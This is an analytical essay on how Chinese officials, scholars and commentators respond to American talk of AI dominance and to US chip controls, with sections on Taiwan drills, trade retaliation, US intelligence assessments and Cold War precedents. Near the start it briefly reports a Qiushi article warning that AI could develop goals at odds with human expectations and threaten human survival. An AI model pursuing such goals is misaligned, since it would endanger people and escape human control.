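In mid-November, a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, Qiushi published a much more worrying article. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about the risk to humanity in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

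If officials came to believe that AI could improve itself very suddenly, in an intelligence explosion, they might see second place as a disaster and stop trusting that they could catch up in one or two cycles. But the danger described in the article was AI with the wrong goals, which would threaten China whichever country built it. Fear of that danger gives both governments a reason to cooperate, but China would have a reason to disrupt American work if it feared an American monopoly.

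The article may be less significant than it appears. Some Chinese readers took the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst". As jacquesthibs points out, the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for anyone to slow down. Chinese developers do not treat self-improving AI as taboo. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improvement as a very plain idea. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

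### The Genesis Mission as a test

Before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China asking people about AI. He came away thinking that China had plenty of skill but lacked the money and the will for an all-out race to AGI. When he asked what might spur the government to act, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile US government project would do so fastest, particularly if its stated goal was American dominance.

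Todd concluded that calling for an American Manhattan Project could be self-defeating. He thought Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to say nothing and hope that Beijing did not change course. If they went ahead anyway, they would need much stricter export controls.

The Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science platform that Trump launched in November 2025, was a rough test of this prediction. It was a heavily publicized state project, the order behind it referred to a race for global technology dominance, and the administration compared it to the Manhattan Project.

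Li Yan, who directs the institute for science, technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), replied within about two weeks. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li called the comparison with the Manhattan Project little more than "a political rallying point". CICIR has ties to the Ministry of State Security, so its scholars may know what ministry officials think.

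Li thought the comparison failed because the two technologies were different. The scientists who built the bomb had to solve a few specific physical and engineering problems, and could do so in secret by concentrating resources. AI improves through continual changes to data, algorithms and computing power, and its value comes from use across a whole society. Talent and money also move between countries much more freely now than they did in wartime. Li therefore argued that no country could monopolise the technology, which amounts to denying that the United States could gain a decisive advantage.

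Li then described obstacles the project might face. The Trump administration had cut federal research funding while making large promises about AI. A president with limited time in office also could not guarantee that a long project would survive. Training AI and running automated laboratories would strain an ageing power grid. Government departments, universities and companies would have to share data and intellectual property that they would rather keep to themselves.

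Li did take American intentions seriously. Trump's order named no country, but Li thought its urgency was clearly aimed at China, and described the mission as a major effort to secure American dominance. Li expected a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Mao Zedong used that phrase in 1938 for his plan to defeat Japan by outlasting it. A government that sees the AI contest this way would prepare for a long effort and have little reason to risk everything on one early battle.

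A team at Fudan University in Shanghai accepted the comparison that Li rejected. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote that the order went well beyond ordinary science planning and was a nationwide mobilisation comparable in scale and policy effort to the Apollo and Manhattan projects. They thought it showed how urgent the Americans considered the competition, and they expected it to change American research and profoundly reshape the competition itself.

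Even so, Xin and colleagues compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon program because both were huge national efforts, and they did not describe it as a bomb. They expected Genesis to make AI the engine of scientific discovery, which is roughly the purpose stated in the order. Someone in Beijing could use their article to argue for a Chinese equivalent, but it would be much less useful for arguing that China had to act before the Americans finished.

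Li and the Fudan scholars may disagree partly because they were writing for different readers. Li was writing for China-US Focus, a website that publishes in English as well as Chinese, and had a reason to tell Americans that their project wasn't frightening anyone. The Fudan scholars first published on the Chinese social media platform WeChat. Two articles are too few to show a pattern, but if Chinese analysts sound more impressed when writing for each other than for foreigners, Li's dismissal is a poor guide to opinion in Beijing.

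Neither reaction looks like the awakening Todd's contact had in mind, but Genesis was a mild version of the project the contact described, with no new money and no aim of building AGI. Li noticed the gap between the label and the budget, which suggests that Chinese specialists can distinguish a slogan from an actual programme. They might react differently if Congress spent heavily on a race to AGI, as the commission had urged in 2024. Todd's contact was also describing what would make China try harder at AI, which is a much smaller step than using force.

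### Confidence with a time limit

Chinese academics can speculate more freely than officials, and some of them advise the government. Their writing shows which arguments are circulating among people officials might consult. It is weak evidence of what Xi himself believes, because nobody outside the leadership knows which of these arguments reach him or which he accepts.

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, often talks to officials from the foreign ministry and the state planning agency. In September 2025 he discussed the Action Plan in an essay for Chinese readers. He understood the American theory of victory well. He wrote that many Americans expected AI to reach a "singularity", after which it would improve itself ever faster and outdo the best human experts in every field. He added that they feared China would reach it first, and were counting on reaching it first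 themselves to win the whole contest.

Di didn't believe it. He compared the American hope to a Daoist's hope of sudden enlightenment and immortality, and suggested that AI might keep getting closer to the singularity without ever reaching it. He thought the hope mostly comforted American companies as Chinese rivals overtook them. He expected the AI investment bubble to grow to the point of hysteria and then burst before the end of 2030.

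In the meantime, Di wanted China to use subsidies, cheap finance and diplomacy to spread its AI to as many countries as possible, even at a loss. Chinese companies gave their models away, which he likened to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. A Chinese leader who agreed with Di would not expect an American breakthrough, and so would have no reason to attack Taiwan to stop one. But Di wrote before the AI advances of 2026, and some of his evidence is out of date. For example, he cited firms that had found writing code with AI less efficient overall than leaving it to programmers.

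Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong was confident for other reasons. In June 2026, he and two co-authors published a paper comparing the countries in energy, chips, infrastructure, AI models and applications, as Chow reports in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*. They found the United States far ahead in advanced chips and infrastructure, China clearly ahead in energy and in applying AI, and the gap in models shrinking to a manageable size. They thought China could dismantle American dominance within 10 to 20 years, partly because its cheap, open models made AI easier for businesses to adopt.

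If Li and his co-authors are right, China should wait, since its position will improve. They accepted that the American lead would deter and delay competitors in the short term. Their confidence also assumes that the contest will last. Someone who accepts their estimate of 10 to 20 years but expects AGI to be decisive by 2030 should be very worried, because China would catch up long after the contest had been decided. Much of the disagreement among Chinese scholars seems to depend on whether the AI contest will have a decisive end.

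In an article published online in July 2026, Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, called the AI race with the United States an existential "knockout game" in which China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security if it failed to change. His remedies, as Laura Zhou describes them in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (2026), were all domestic. He called for strong support for open-source AI, to counter expensive, closed American models, and for "unconventional" ways of training and paying AI researchers.

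Huang's most radical proposal was to move basic AI research from state universities to leading technology companies. He thought that the universities' rigid bureaucratic targets stifled the chaotic creativity that breakthroughs need. Wanting this change gave him good reason to describe the alternative as national defeat, so his alarm may serve much the same purpose as American companies' warnings about China. But a scholar in China takes a greater risk by saying that the country might lose than by saying that it will win, so his warning probably deserves more weight than another prediction of victory.

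Other academics rejected the American account of the contest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in *Beyond the AI race* that rivalry should not be the only thing that defines AI's future. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that calling AI "super intelligence" could not hide how little the enormous spending on it had raised productivity outside the technology industry. Jiang also thought current models could handle only explicit, repetitive work, which was probably already wrong in October 2026. An analyst who underestimates American AI is unlikely to panic about it, at least until they realize their mistake.

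People also express confidence in private. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a podcaster who met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024 and found "quiet confidence" that the United States could not stop China's rise and that China would manage to train its AI despite the chip controls. People said the government planned to build data centres and make the necessary chips at home. This account is second-hand and comes from people with money in Chinese technology, but it suggests that the public confidence is at least partly sincere.

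### Commentators and the calls to slow down

Commentators have made the most combative replies. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia in September 2026 that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He accused the United States of turning AI into a weapon. The headline of ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) attributed his warning to China itself.

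Gao does not speak for the government, and he didn't threaten force. He thought China could prevent American dominance by giving away its AI and by using its hold over rare earths, which the Americans need to turn AI into weapons. His vow shows that someone can say this abroad without embarrassing Beijing too badly, but not whether Xi has made the same decision or what Xi would do if open models and rare earths were not enough.

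Experts told the Global Times that both the American officials who opposed a pause in AI development and the executives who wanted one hoped to hold China back. The Russian outlet Sputnik republished the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). In it, Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that the executives' talk was meant to press competitors not to close the gap. He predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it continued.

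Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the companies wanted an excuse for having spent so much without gaining an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, at a research academy for trade, attributed the whole debate to American zero-sum thinking, saying Americans "always assume" that others will treat them the way they would treat others.

The suspicion had some basis. Amodei had called for a slowdown together with tighter chip controls and action against Chinese copying of American models, so China would have given up more than the United States. A proposal to slow down that left the controls unchanged would be a fairer test of whether Chinese commentators can believe any American restraint is sincere. If they can't, softer speeches would do little to calm them. In the spiral model, each government's fears can eventually make even a conciliatory gesture look like a trick.

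Chinese state media have published arguments for developing superintelligence slowly. Early in 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The interviewer complained that some developed countries were pursuing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng wanted to keep its development from becoming an arms race. He said that a country might build the first superintelligence alone but would need the rest of the world's help to make it safe, and that it was better to go a little slower than to rush humanity into disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry".

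The idea of slowing down was therefore acceptable when a Chinese scientist proposed it, but it drew a hostile reply seven months later when an American executive combined it with a warning about China.

The experts in the Global Times article were angry about containment, but they didn't sound desperate. The newspaper cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent. The experts took the American debate as a sign that Washington was anxious about losing its lead. Someone who believes that will expect more hostile measures from the United States but also expect China to keep catching up, which is roughly the opposite of seeing a closing window.

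### How often does Taiwan come up?

Among these officials, scholars and commentators, only Huang Ping connected the AI contest with the balance across the Taiwan Strait. Zhou's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, summarised him as warning that failure to reform could bring a decline in power that "could even shift cross-strait leverage". If AI made China weaker relative to the United States, Beijing might find it harder to press Taiwan later than now, which is close to the reasoning behind a closing window. But Huang was arguing for open-source AI and better research to avoid the decline, not for a strike before it happened.

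Zheng Yongnian, who works at the same university and is one of China's best-known political scientists, discussed both AI and Taiwan in an interview in September 2025. In Sinification's translation, *Sinicising AI*, he expected AI to deepen tensions between countries and was somewhat pessimistic about its effects. When the interviewer turned to Taiwan, he didn't bring up AI. He called for "strategic patience", with force as a last resort. He wanted Beijing to study how West Germany had attracted East Germans with citizenship and a generous exchange rate, and had used a special tax to pay for unification.

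The others' silence about Taiwan is weak evidence, because most of them were answering questions about AI and had no particular reason to mention the island. Writers on Taiwan, especially in military journals, would be more likely to make the connection. Anyone planning an attack would also keep quiet about its timing.

But if Beijing regarded an American AGI breakthrough as grounds for war and wanted to prevent one, it would have a reason to say so, since a threat can deter only people who have heard it. Mao Ning, Lin Jian and Guo Jiakun had the chance to issue such a warning and instead talked about openness and cooperation.

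## Has Beijing acted on American words, or on the chip controls behind them?

Chinese spokespeople haven't threatened force over American AI, but a government can prepare for war without saying so. Taiwan's defence ministry counts the Chinese military aircraft and ships around the island every day, and Beijing publishes its export rules, but the cause of any particular move is much harder to identify than the move itself.

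On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order that renamed AI "super intelligence". The next day 23 Chinese aircraft flew near Taiwan, more than from 24 to 28 September combined, but the increase may not have been a reaction to the order. The flights came on the eve of China's National Day, and *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), from a monitoring project at George Mason University, records that the quiet spell before them coincided with Xi's visit to Washington. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, Taiwan counted no Chinese aircraft, because China was on holiday.

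Coincidences like these are bound to happen. Suppose that notable American speeches, chip rules and arms sales come at random and together average one a month. A Chinese drill unrelated to them would still have a 63 per cent chance of starting within a month after one of them.

American signals also tend to arrive together. Between late November and mid-December 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, allowed Nvidia to sell a better chip to China, signed another order about AI dominance and approved a large arms package for Taiwan. China held a major drill around the island at the end of December, but the dates alone can't show which of these mattered, if any did. Real progress in AI also makes the effect of American rhetoric harder to isolate. When American models improve, executives boast more, Congress wants tighter controls and China has more reason to invest, even if Beijing ignores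 the speeches.

### Two years of signals and responses

The table sets American talk and American chip rules beside China's actions. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Period | American talk | American chip rules | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2024 | Commission urges a Manhattan Project for AGI | Tightened on 2 December | Banned exports of three chip-related minerals to the US (3 December); held an unnamed drill with about 90 ships (9–11 December) |
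| Jan–June 2025 | Trump's first AI order; Vance's Paris speech | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped in April; Biden's worldwide rule dropped in May | Held the Strait Thunder drill (1–2 April); required licences for seven rare earths (4 April); flew 458 sorties in May |
| July–Oct 2025 | AI Action Plan | H20 sales allowed in July; blacklist extended to subsidiaries on 29 September | Launched "AI+" plan (August); widened rare-earth controls (9 October); flew 444 sorties in September and 318 in October |
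| Nov–Dec 2025 | Genesis Mission; "dominance across many domains" | Subsidiary rule suspended; sales of the better H200 chip allowed | Suspended October's rare-earth controls; launched AI science system (23 December); held the Justice Mission drill (29–30 December) |
| Jan–Oct 2026 | Anthropic's *2028* essay; "Super Intelligence" order and task force | H200 sales allowed under licence | Flew 2,264 sorties, against 4,569 in the same months of 2025; agreed to formal AI talks |
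| Nov 2026 | Trump speaks of both guardrails and opposition to strong regulation | Tightened on 16 November | Massed over 100 ships early in the month; flew 294 sorties |

### Trade measures and chip spending

China has reacted most clearly through trade. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced memory chips and chipmaking tools to China and blacklisted about 140 more companies. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons.

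Something similar happened in autumn 2025. On 29 September the Trump administration extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later Beijing announced much wider controls on rare earths, including special reviews for buyers who wanted the minerals for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each government then suspended its new rule for a year. China had used its control of minerals, without any military threat, to get an American restriction suspended.

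The cause of the earlier rare-earth restrictions is less clear. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat them as a reply to American technology controls, but Beijing imposed them two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, which seem at least as likely a cause.

Beijing did not respond to any speech or strategy document in the table as quickly as it responded to chip controls with the December 2024 ban. That is consistent with the idea that governments give more weight to actions that burden the sender than to words alone. But it may only mean that a trade ministry has a more obvious way to answer a trade rule than a speech.

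China set up its first big national fund to build up its own chip industry in 2014, eight years before Biden's main controls and long before most politicians had heard of AGI. It added a second fund in 2019 and a third in May 2024. The third had 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, slightly more than the first two combined. The controls probably made Beijing spend more on a goal it already had. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project six months after the third fund was set up, so that call can't explain the fund.

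Chip controls also seem to have changed the kind of AI work Chinese companies do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their interest in other kinds of progress both to the constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy priorities.

The AI science system that China launched on 23 December 2025 looks more like an answer to American talk. It came 29 days after Trump's Genesis Mission and has a similar purpose. Researchers type in a request, and the system breaks the work into steps, finds computing power, runs simulations and writes up the results. The Star's reprint of a South China Morning Post article, *China launches super-powered AI science system*, presented it as a rival to the Genesis Mission.

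China must have started work on the system before Genesis, because 29 days is too short a time to build it. The system runs on a national network of more than 30 supercomputing centres that China began in 2023 and opened as a platform in April 2024. Beijing's "AI+" plan had also called for AI to speed up scientific discovery in August 2025, three months before Genesis. Genesis might still have affected the launch date or the publicity.

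The Star also described Genesis as Washington's answer to China's plans, so the same article cast each project as a response to the other. In a security dilemma, each side can sincerely believe that the other started the rivalry. An American official who read only the headline might conclude that China was rushing to match Genesis, and ask Congress for more money.

### The reasons Beijing gave for its drills

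China has held large drills around Taiwan since August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Tracker of China's military exercises around Taiwan* lists six such drills up to April 2025. Each followed something a Taiwanese president or a senior American politician had done.

China began its Joint Sword-2024A military exercise on 23 May 2024, three days after Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, took office. Chinese officials called it a punishment for "separatist acts" and a warning against outside interference, according to CSIS's *How Is China Responding to the Inauguration of Taiwan’s President William Lai?*. In his National Day speech that October, Lai said China had no right to represent Taiwan, and Joint Sword-2024B followed four days later. The second exercise lasted only about 13 hours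 but involved 153 aircraft, a record for one day.

The unnamed drill that December came three weeks after the commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project and a week after the new chip controls. No other large drill in the period came so soon after a tightening of the rules. But Lai had also just returned from a Pacific tour with stops in Hawaii and Guam, and a similar trip had set off a drill in April 2023, after his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen, met House Speaker Kevin McCarthy in the United States.

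China's Strait Thunder exercise in April 2025 involved 135 aircraft and 38 naval vessels. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Beijing described it as a warning after Lai labelled China a "hostile foreign force".

Justice Mission, at the end of 2025, was more aggressive in some ways. Taiwan counted 130 sorties on the first day and 71 on the second. China's army also fired 27 rockets into the sea, ten of which landed within 24 nautical miles of the coast, closer than any earlier Chinese projectile, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian blamed Lai's "separatist" government and its "massive and desperate arms purchase", a reference to an American package worth $11.1 billion. In China Daily, *PLA drills* (Meng and Xu-Pan, 2025) also presented the exercise as a warning about the arms sale. But when a reporter asked whether it was a response to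 the sale, the defence ministry's spokesperson repeated the usual language about separatists and "external interference forces", as translated by the Taiwan Security Monitor.

Beijing mentions neither AI nor chips among these reasons. That is some evidence that they didn't motivate the drills, because Beijing had plenty of chances to mention them. But Chinese officials use drills to punish Taiwan's leaders and discourage foreigners from helping them. Even if the officials feared American AI, they would gain little by naming it as the reason for a drill, since Lai doesn't control what American AI companies build.

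The stated reasons may also be excuses. The Global Taiwan Institute doubts that the arms sale caused Justice Mission, because such a large exercise takes a long time to plan. It suggests that Chinese leaders may prepare a drill and then wait for an event they can blame. CSIS suggests that Beijing may have delayed Joint Sword-2024B partly to avoid unsettling investors, because the finance minister was announcing measures to support the economy that weekend. If the stated reasons don't explain the drills, the absence of AI from those reasons is weaker evidence that AI played no part.

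China's legislators wrote down conditions for using force in the National People’s Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005). Article 8 covers three situations:

- "Taiwan independence" forces bring about the island's secession
- a major incident occurs that would lead to secession
- the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

In the official English version, the state "shall" use "non-peaceful means" in these cases, although the Chinese word, 得, can also mean "may". None of the conditions concerns technology, which is unsurprising in a law from 2005.

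The third condition is loose enough that American AI could indirectly lead Beijing to invoke it. If AI made Taiwan so much easier to defend that Chinese pressure no longer worried its voters, Beijing could say that peaceful reunification had become impossible. The government and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, decide when to act under the law and only have to report promptly to the legislature. They could use the law to justify a war they had chosen for other reasons, without having to mention AI.

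### When talk and chip rules pulled apart

From July 2025 to November 2026, American talk and chip policy mostly moved in different directions. The Action Plan announced a race for global dominance about a week after the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Nvidia had to route these chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

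Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected AGI within a few years and thought second place would be fatal would probably have wanted every chip it could get, as would one stockpiling before a war over Taiwan. Beijing seems to have cared more about building up its own chip industry, though it may also have been bargaining for something better.

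China's air activity near Taiwan fell sharply in 2026, when it should have risen if American talk of dominance by itself made China more aggressive. China flew about half as many sorties in the first ten months as it had a year earlier, and every month was below the same month of 2025. It flew 274 sorties in May 2026, the month Anthropic published its essay on extending the American lead. That was the highest monthly total of the year to that point but 40 per cent below May 2025, according to Connell and Walberg (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, May 2026 Update*.

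One explanation is that the talk had little effect on the military. Another is that it did cause alarm, but looser chip rules and better relations with Trump offset it. American officials have given other reasons why Beijing might hold back, including purges in the army and hopes for Taiwan's next election. Sixteen months of data can't show which of these explanations hold, but they do count against the claim that loud American talk soon leads to more Chinese aircraft near Taiwan.

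Pressure at sea didn't fall in the same way. Taiwan detected at most 46 Chinese coast guard and other official ships a month from January to May 2026, but more than 100 in June and 165 in October. China may have switched to a kind of pressure that attracts less attention abroad.

October 2025, during the rare-earth dispute, was probably the most hostile month of the chip and minerals conflict, but China flew fewer sorties around Taiwan that month than in any other that year. If chip controls were pushing Beijing towards force, some sign of it might have appeared then. China used export licences to fight the dispute instead. However, Xi was about to meet Trump and had a reason to keep things calm around Taiwan.

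Washington tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, just before another meeting between the American and Chinese leaders. The new rule restricts exports to foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The administration was divided over chip sales, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had challenged the commerce secretary about them earlier that month. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials prepared for Chinese retaliation.

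The next day Nvidia revealed that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). This was the second piece of bad news about chips for Chinese leaders in two days. From 14 to 20 November, an average of four Chinese aircraft a day flew near Taiwan (Connell, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, 2026).

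Activity rose later, to 33 aircraft on 27 November, but the busiest day of the month and the year was 2 November, with 49, two weeks before the new rule. The quiet week also coincided with the summit in Shenzhen, and China could still retaliate. A better test will come if talk of dominance and tight controls both continue into 2027 without a summit to keep things calm.

### What American intelligence agencies think

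The American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. According to Focus Taiwan, they judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timeline for unification. They thought China would probably keep trying to create the conditions for eventual unification without a war. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Intelligence*, an article for the Arms Control Association, that the agencies also said Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would carry "a high risk of failure".

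U.S. intelligence agencies expected Beijing to consider its army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. They didn't list AI, though it could affect both the army's readiness and the American decision. According to the Taipei Times (2026), they mentioned chips as something a war would disrupt, not as a reason for China to start one. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, covered AI and Taiwan separately when she presented the assessment to the Senate. She said that China aimed to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, in remarks published as ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). If Beijing expects to meet that goal, it has a reason to wait before acting on Taiwan.

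The agencies came closer to describing a fear of a closing window when they wrote that China threatens force partly to counter what it sees as an American attempt "to use Taiwan to undermine China's rise" (quoted in Army Times, 2026). Chinese leaders who believe this could easily see chip controls as part of the same plan, since the best chips come from Taiwan.

The agencies also thought that one American technology programme, Trump's Golden Dome missile-defence project, was frightening Beijing. They wrote that Chinese officials probably fear it will make Washington more willing to attack in a crisis. Fearon considers the same worry about nuclear retaliation in the case of AGI. Liang summarises the agencies as saying that this fear probably explains China's interest in arms control in space. So a technology that threatens China's nuclear deterrent can alarm its leaders and still lead them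 to propose talks.

The US assessment that China does not currently plan to attack Taiwan in 2027 doesn't contradict the Pentagon's December 2025 report that China was on course to be able to win a war over Taiwan by then, since China could have that ability without planning to use it. The assessment still calls for caution because its public version gave little of its reasoning and appeared while Trump was taking a softer line on China, as noted in The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). It also covers only current plans, which a leader who came to fear an American breakthrough could change.

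### Would anyone see it coming?

One objection to all this evidence is that a leader who meant to attack Taiwan because of AI would hide it. A government that had given up on deterrence and wanted to destroy the chip supply would need surprise. If China announced that American progress towards AGI was grounds for war, American companies would stockpile chips, TSMC would hurry to build more plants abroad and Taiwan would prepare.

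The objection is a good one, and it means silence should change people's minds only a little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Beijing is secretly reasoning this way. The analyst expects an 80 per cent chance of seeing no public sign if it is, and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. After seeing none, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 8.6 per cent.

Preparations for a full invasion would be harder to hide than the reasoning behind it, because China would have to gather ships, troops, fuel and medical supplies on a scale visible to satellites. A blockade needs much less preparation, and China has been rehearsing one for years.

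In early November 2026 China massed more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region without announcing a drill. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese security official called this "silent intimidation" and said it was larger than Justice Mission. The official thought China was practising a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific. Beijing said its aircraft carrier's part was routine, and a foreign intelligence source noted that China usually holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) judged that the activity that autumn was probably several overlapping operations, not one exercise.

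While the ships were still at sea, Xi gave a speech urging peaceful reunification and didn't mention force (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped*, 2026). If specialists can't agree on what such a fleet is doing, they might not recognise a real blockade until it had begun.

Analysts could still look at whether Beijing seems to time its actions around political events or American progress in chips and AI. A leader racing to act before American chip plants opened or American AI pulled ahead would have less reason to wait for a convenient political moment as time passed. In 2026 China still seemed willing to wait. It flew fewer aircraft near Taiwan during Xi's visit to Washington and the Shenzhen summit, and it sent none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

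## What happened when earlier American governments announced technological superiority?

What China's leaders say to each other about American AI may stay secret for decades. Historians know more about what Soviet leaders said because Russia and its former allies have opened some of their archives. The United States displayed or announced a technological lead over the Soviet Union three times during the Cold War.

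### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest, because his spies had been reporting on the Manhattan Project for years. Thirteen days later an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, a more convincing demonstration than any that has accompanied a later American claim to superiority.

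In October 1945 Truman tried to be reassuring, saying that America's possession of the bomb threatened no nation and that his government regarded it as a sacred trust. But Stalin had already turned a small wartime project into a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, putting his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge two weeks after Hiroshima.

Stalin sounded unworried in public. In September 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, while he was pouring money and prison labour into making one. Chinese spokespeople's calm replies to American talk about AI could hide a similar effort.

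Soviet scientists tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, having copied an American design that spies had given them. American intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

Stalin didn't go to war during those four years, but he took one serious risk in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Western powers supplied the city by air, and the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Stalin let the airlift continue and ended the blockade in May 1949. The dispute was over the future of Germany and a new currency in the western zones, so the blockade is poor evidence that the American bomb had made Stalin reckless.

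Historians disagree about how much the American atomic monopoly restrained Stalin. Winston Churchill said in 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from Communist rule. Sceptics reply that the Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people and that Stalin showed little sign of wanting another big war. The American arsenal was also small, at about 50 bombs in mid-1948. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet bomb, thinks the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also harder to bargain with, because he thought concessions would look like weakness.

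Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build an atomic bomb, but Truman rejected preventive war. The temptation to strike was therefore more obvious in the country that was ahead. Burdette and Demelash would expect the same with AGI.

### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". Once in office, Kennedy's officials discovered that the United States was ahead. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that they had worked this out by February or March 1961.

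Gilpatric gave the details on 21 October 1961 in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. Even after a surprise attack, it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could in a first strike. Any enemy move that led the United States to use these forces would be "an act of self-destruction", according to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*.

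Gilpatric had two audiences in mind, as he recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). They were the Soviet leadership, which was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and America's European allies, whom the administration wanted to spend more on conventional forces.

Khrushchev already knew how few long-range missiles he had. He learned from Gilpatric that the Americans knew too, so he could no longer bluff.

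Kahan and Long (1972) argued in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the American lead and the way officials advertised it pushed Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba. If the Americans could count his missiles, they could also find them, and his launchers and bomber bases were easy to destroy. Kennedy had meanwhile tripled the rate at which the United States built missile submarines, and kept to that plan after learning that the missile gap was a myth. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered Gilpatric by accusing the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack".

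Other American statements added to the fear. Early in 1962 Kennedy said the United States must be ready to use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. In June his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that in a nuclear war the United States would aim at military targets and spare cities. He may have meant this to sound humane, but in Moscow it sounded like a plan to disarm the Soviet Union.

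Khrushchev could have answered by building more intercontinental missiles, but that would have taken years and money he wanted for other things. He already had plenty of medium-range missiles, and from Cuba these could reach Washington and New York. Kahan and Long say the deployment suddenly doubled the number of warheads that Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver to the United States. In the memoir excerpt *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, Ellsberg (2022), an analyst who had helped draft the speech, accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

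Khrushchev gave a different explanation on 30 October 1962, two days after agreeing to withdraw the missiles. He told visiting Czechoslovak leaders that he had sent the missiles to save Cuba from an American invasion. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) also record him saying that they had little military importance, because he could hit the United States from elsewhere. He had good reason to fear an invasion. The United States had sponsored a failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and in 1962 it planned an exercise in which marines would overthrow a dictator code-named Ortsac, or Castro spelled backwards.

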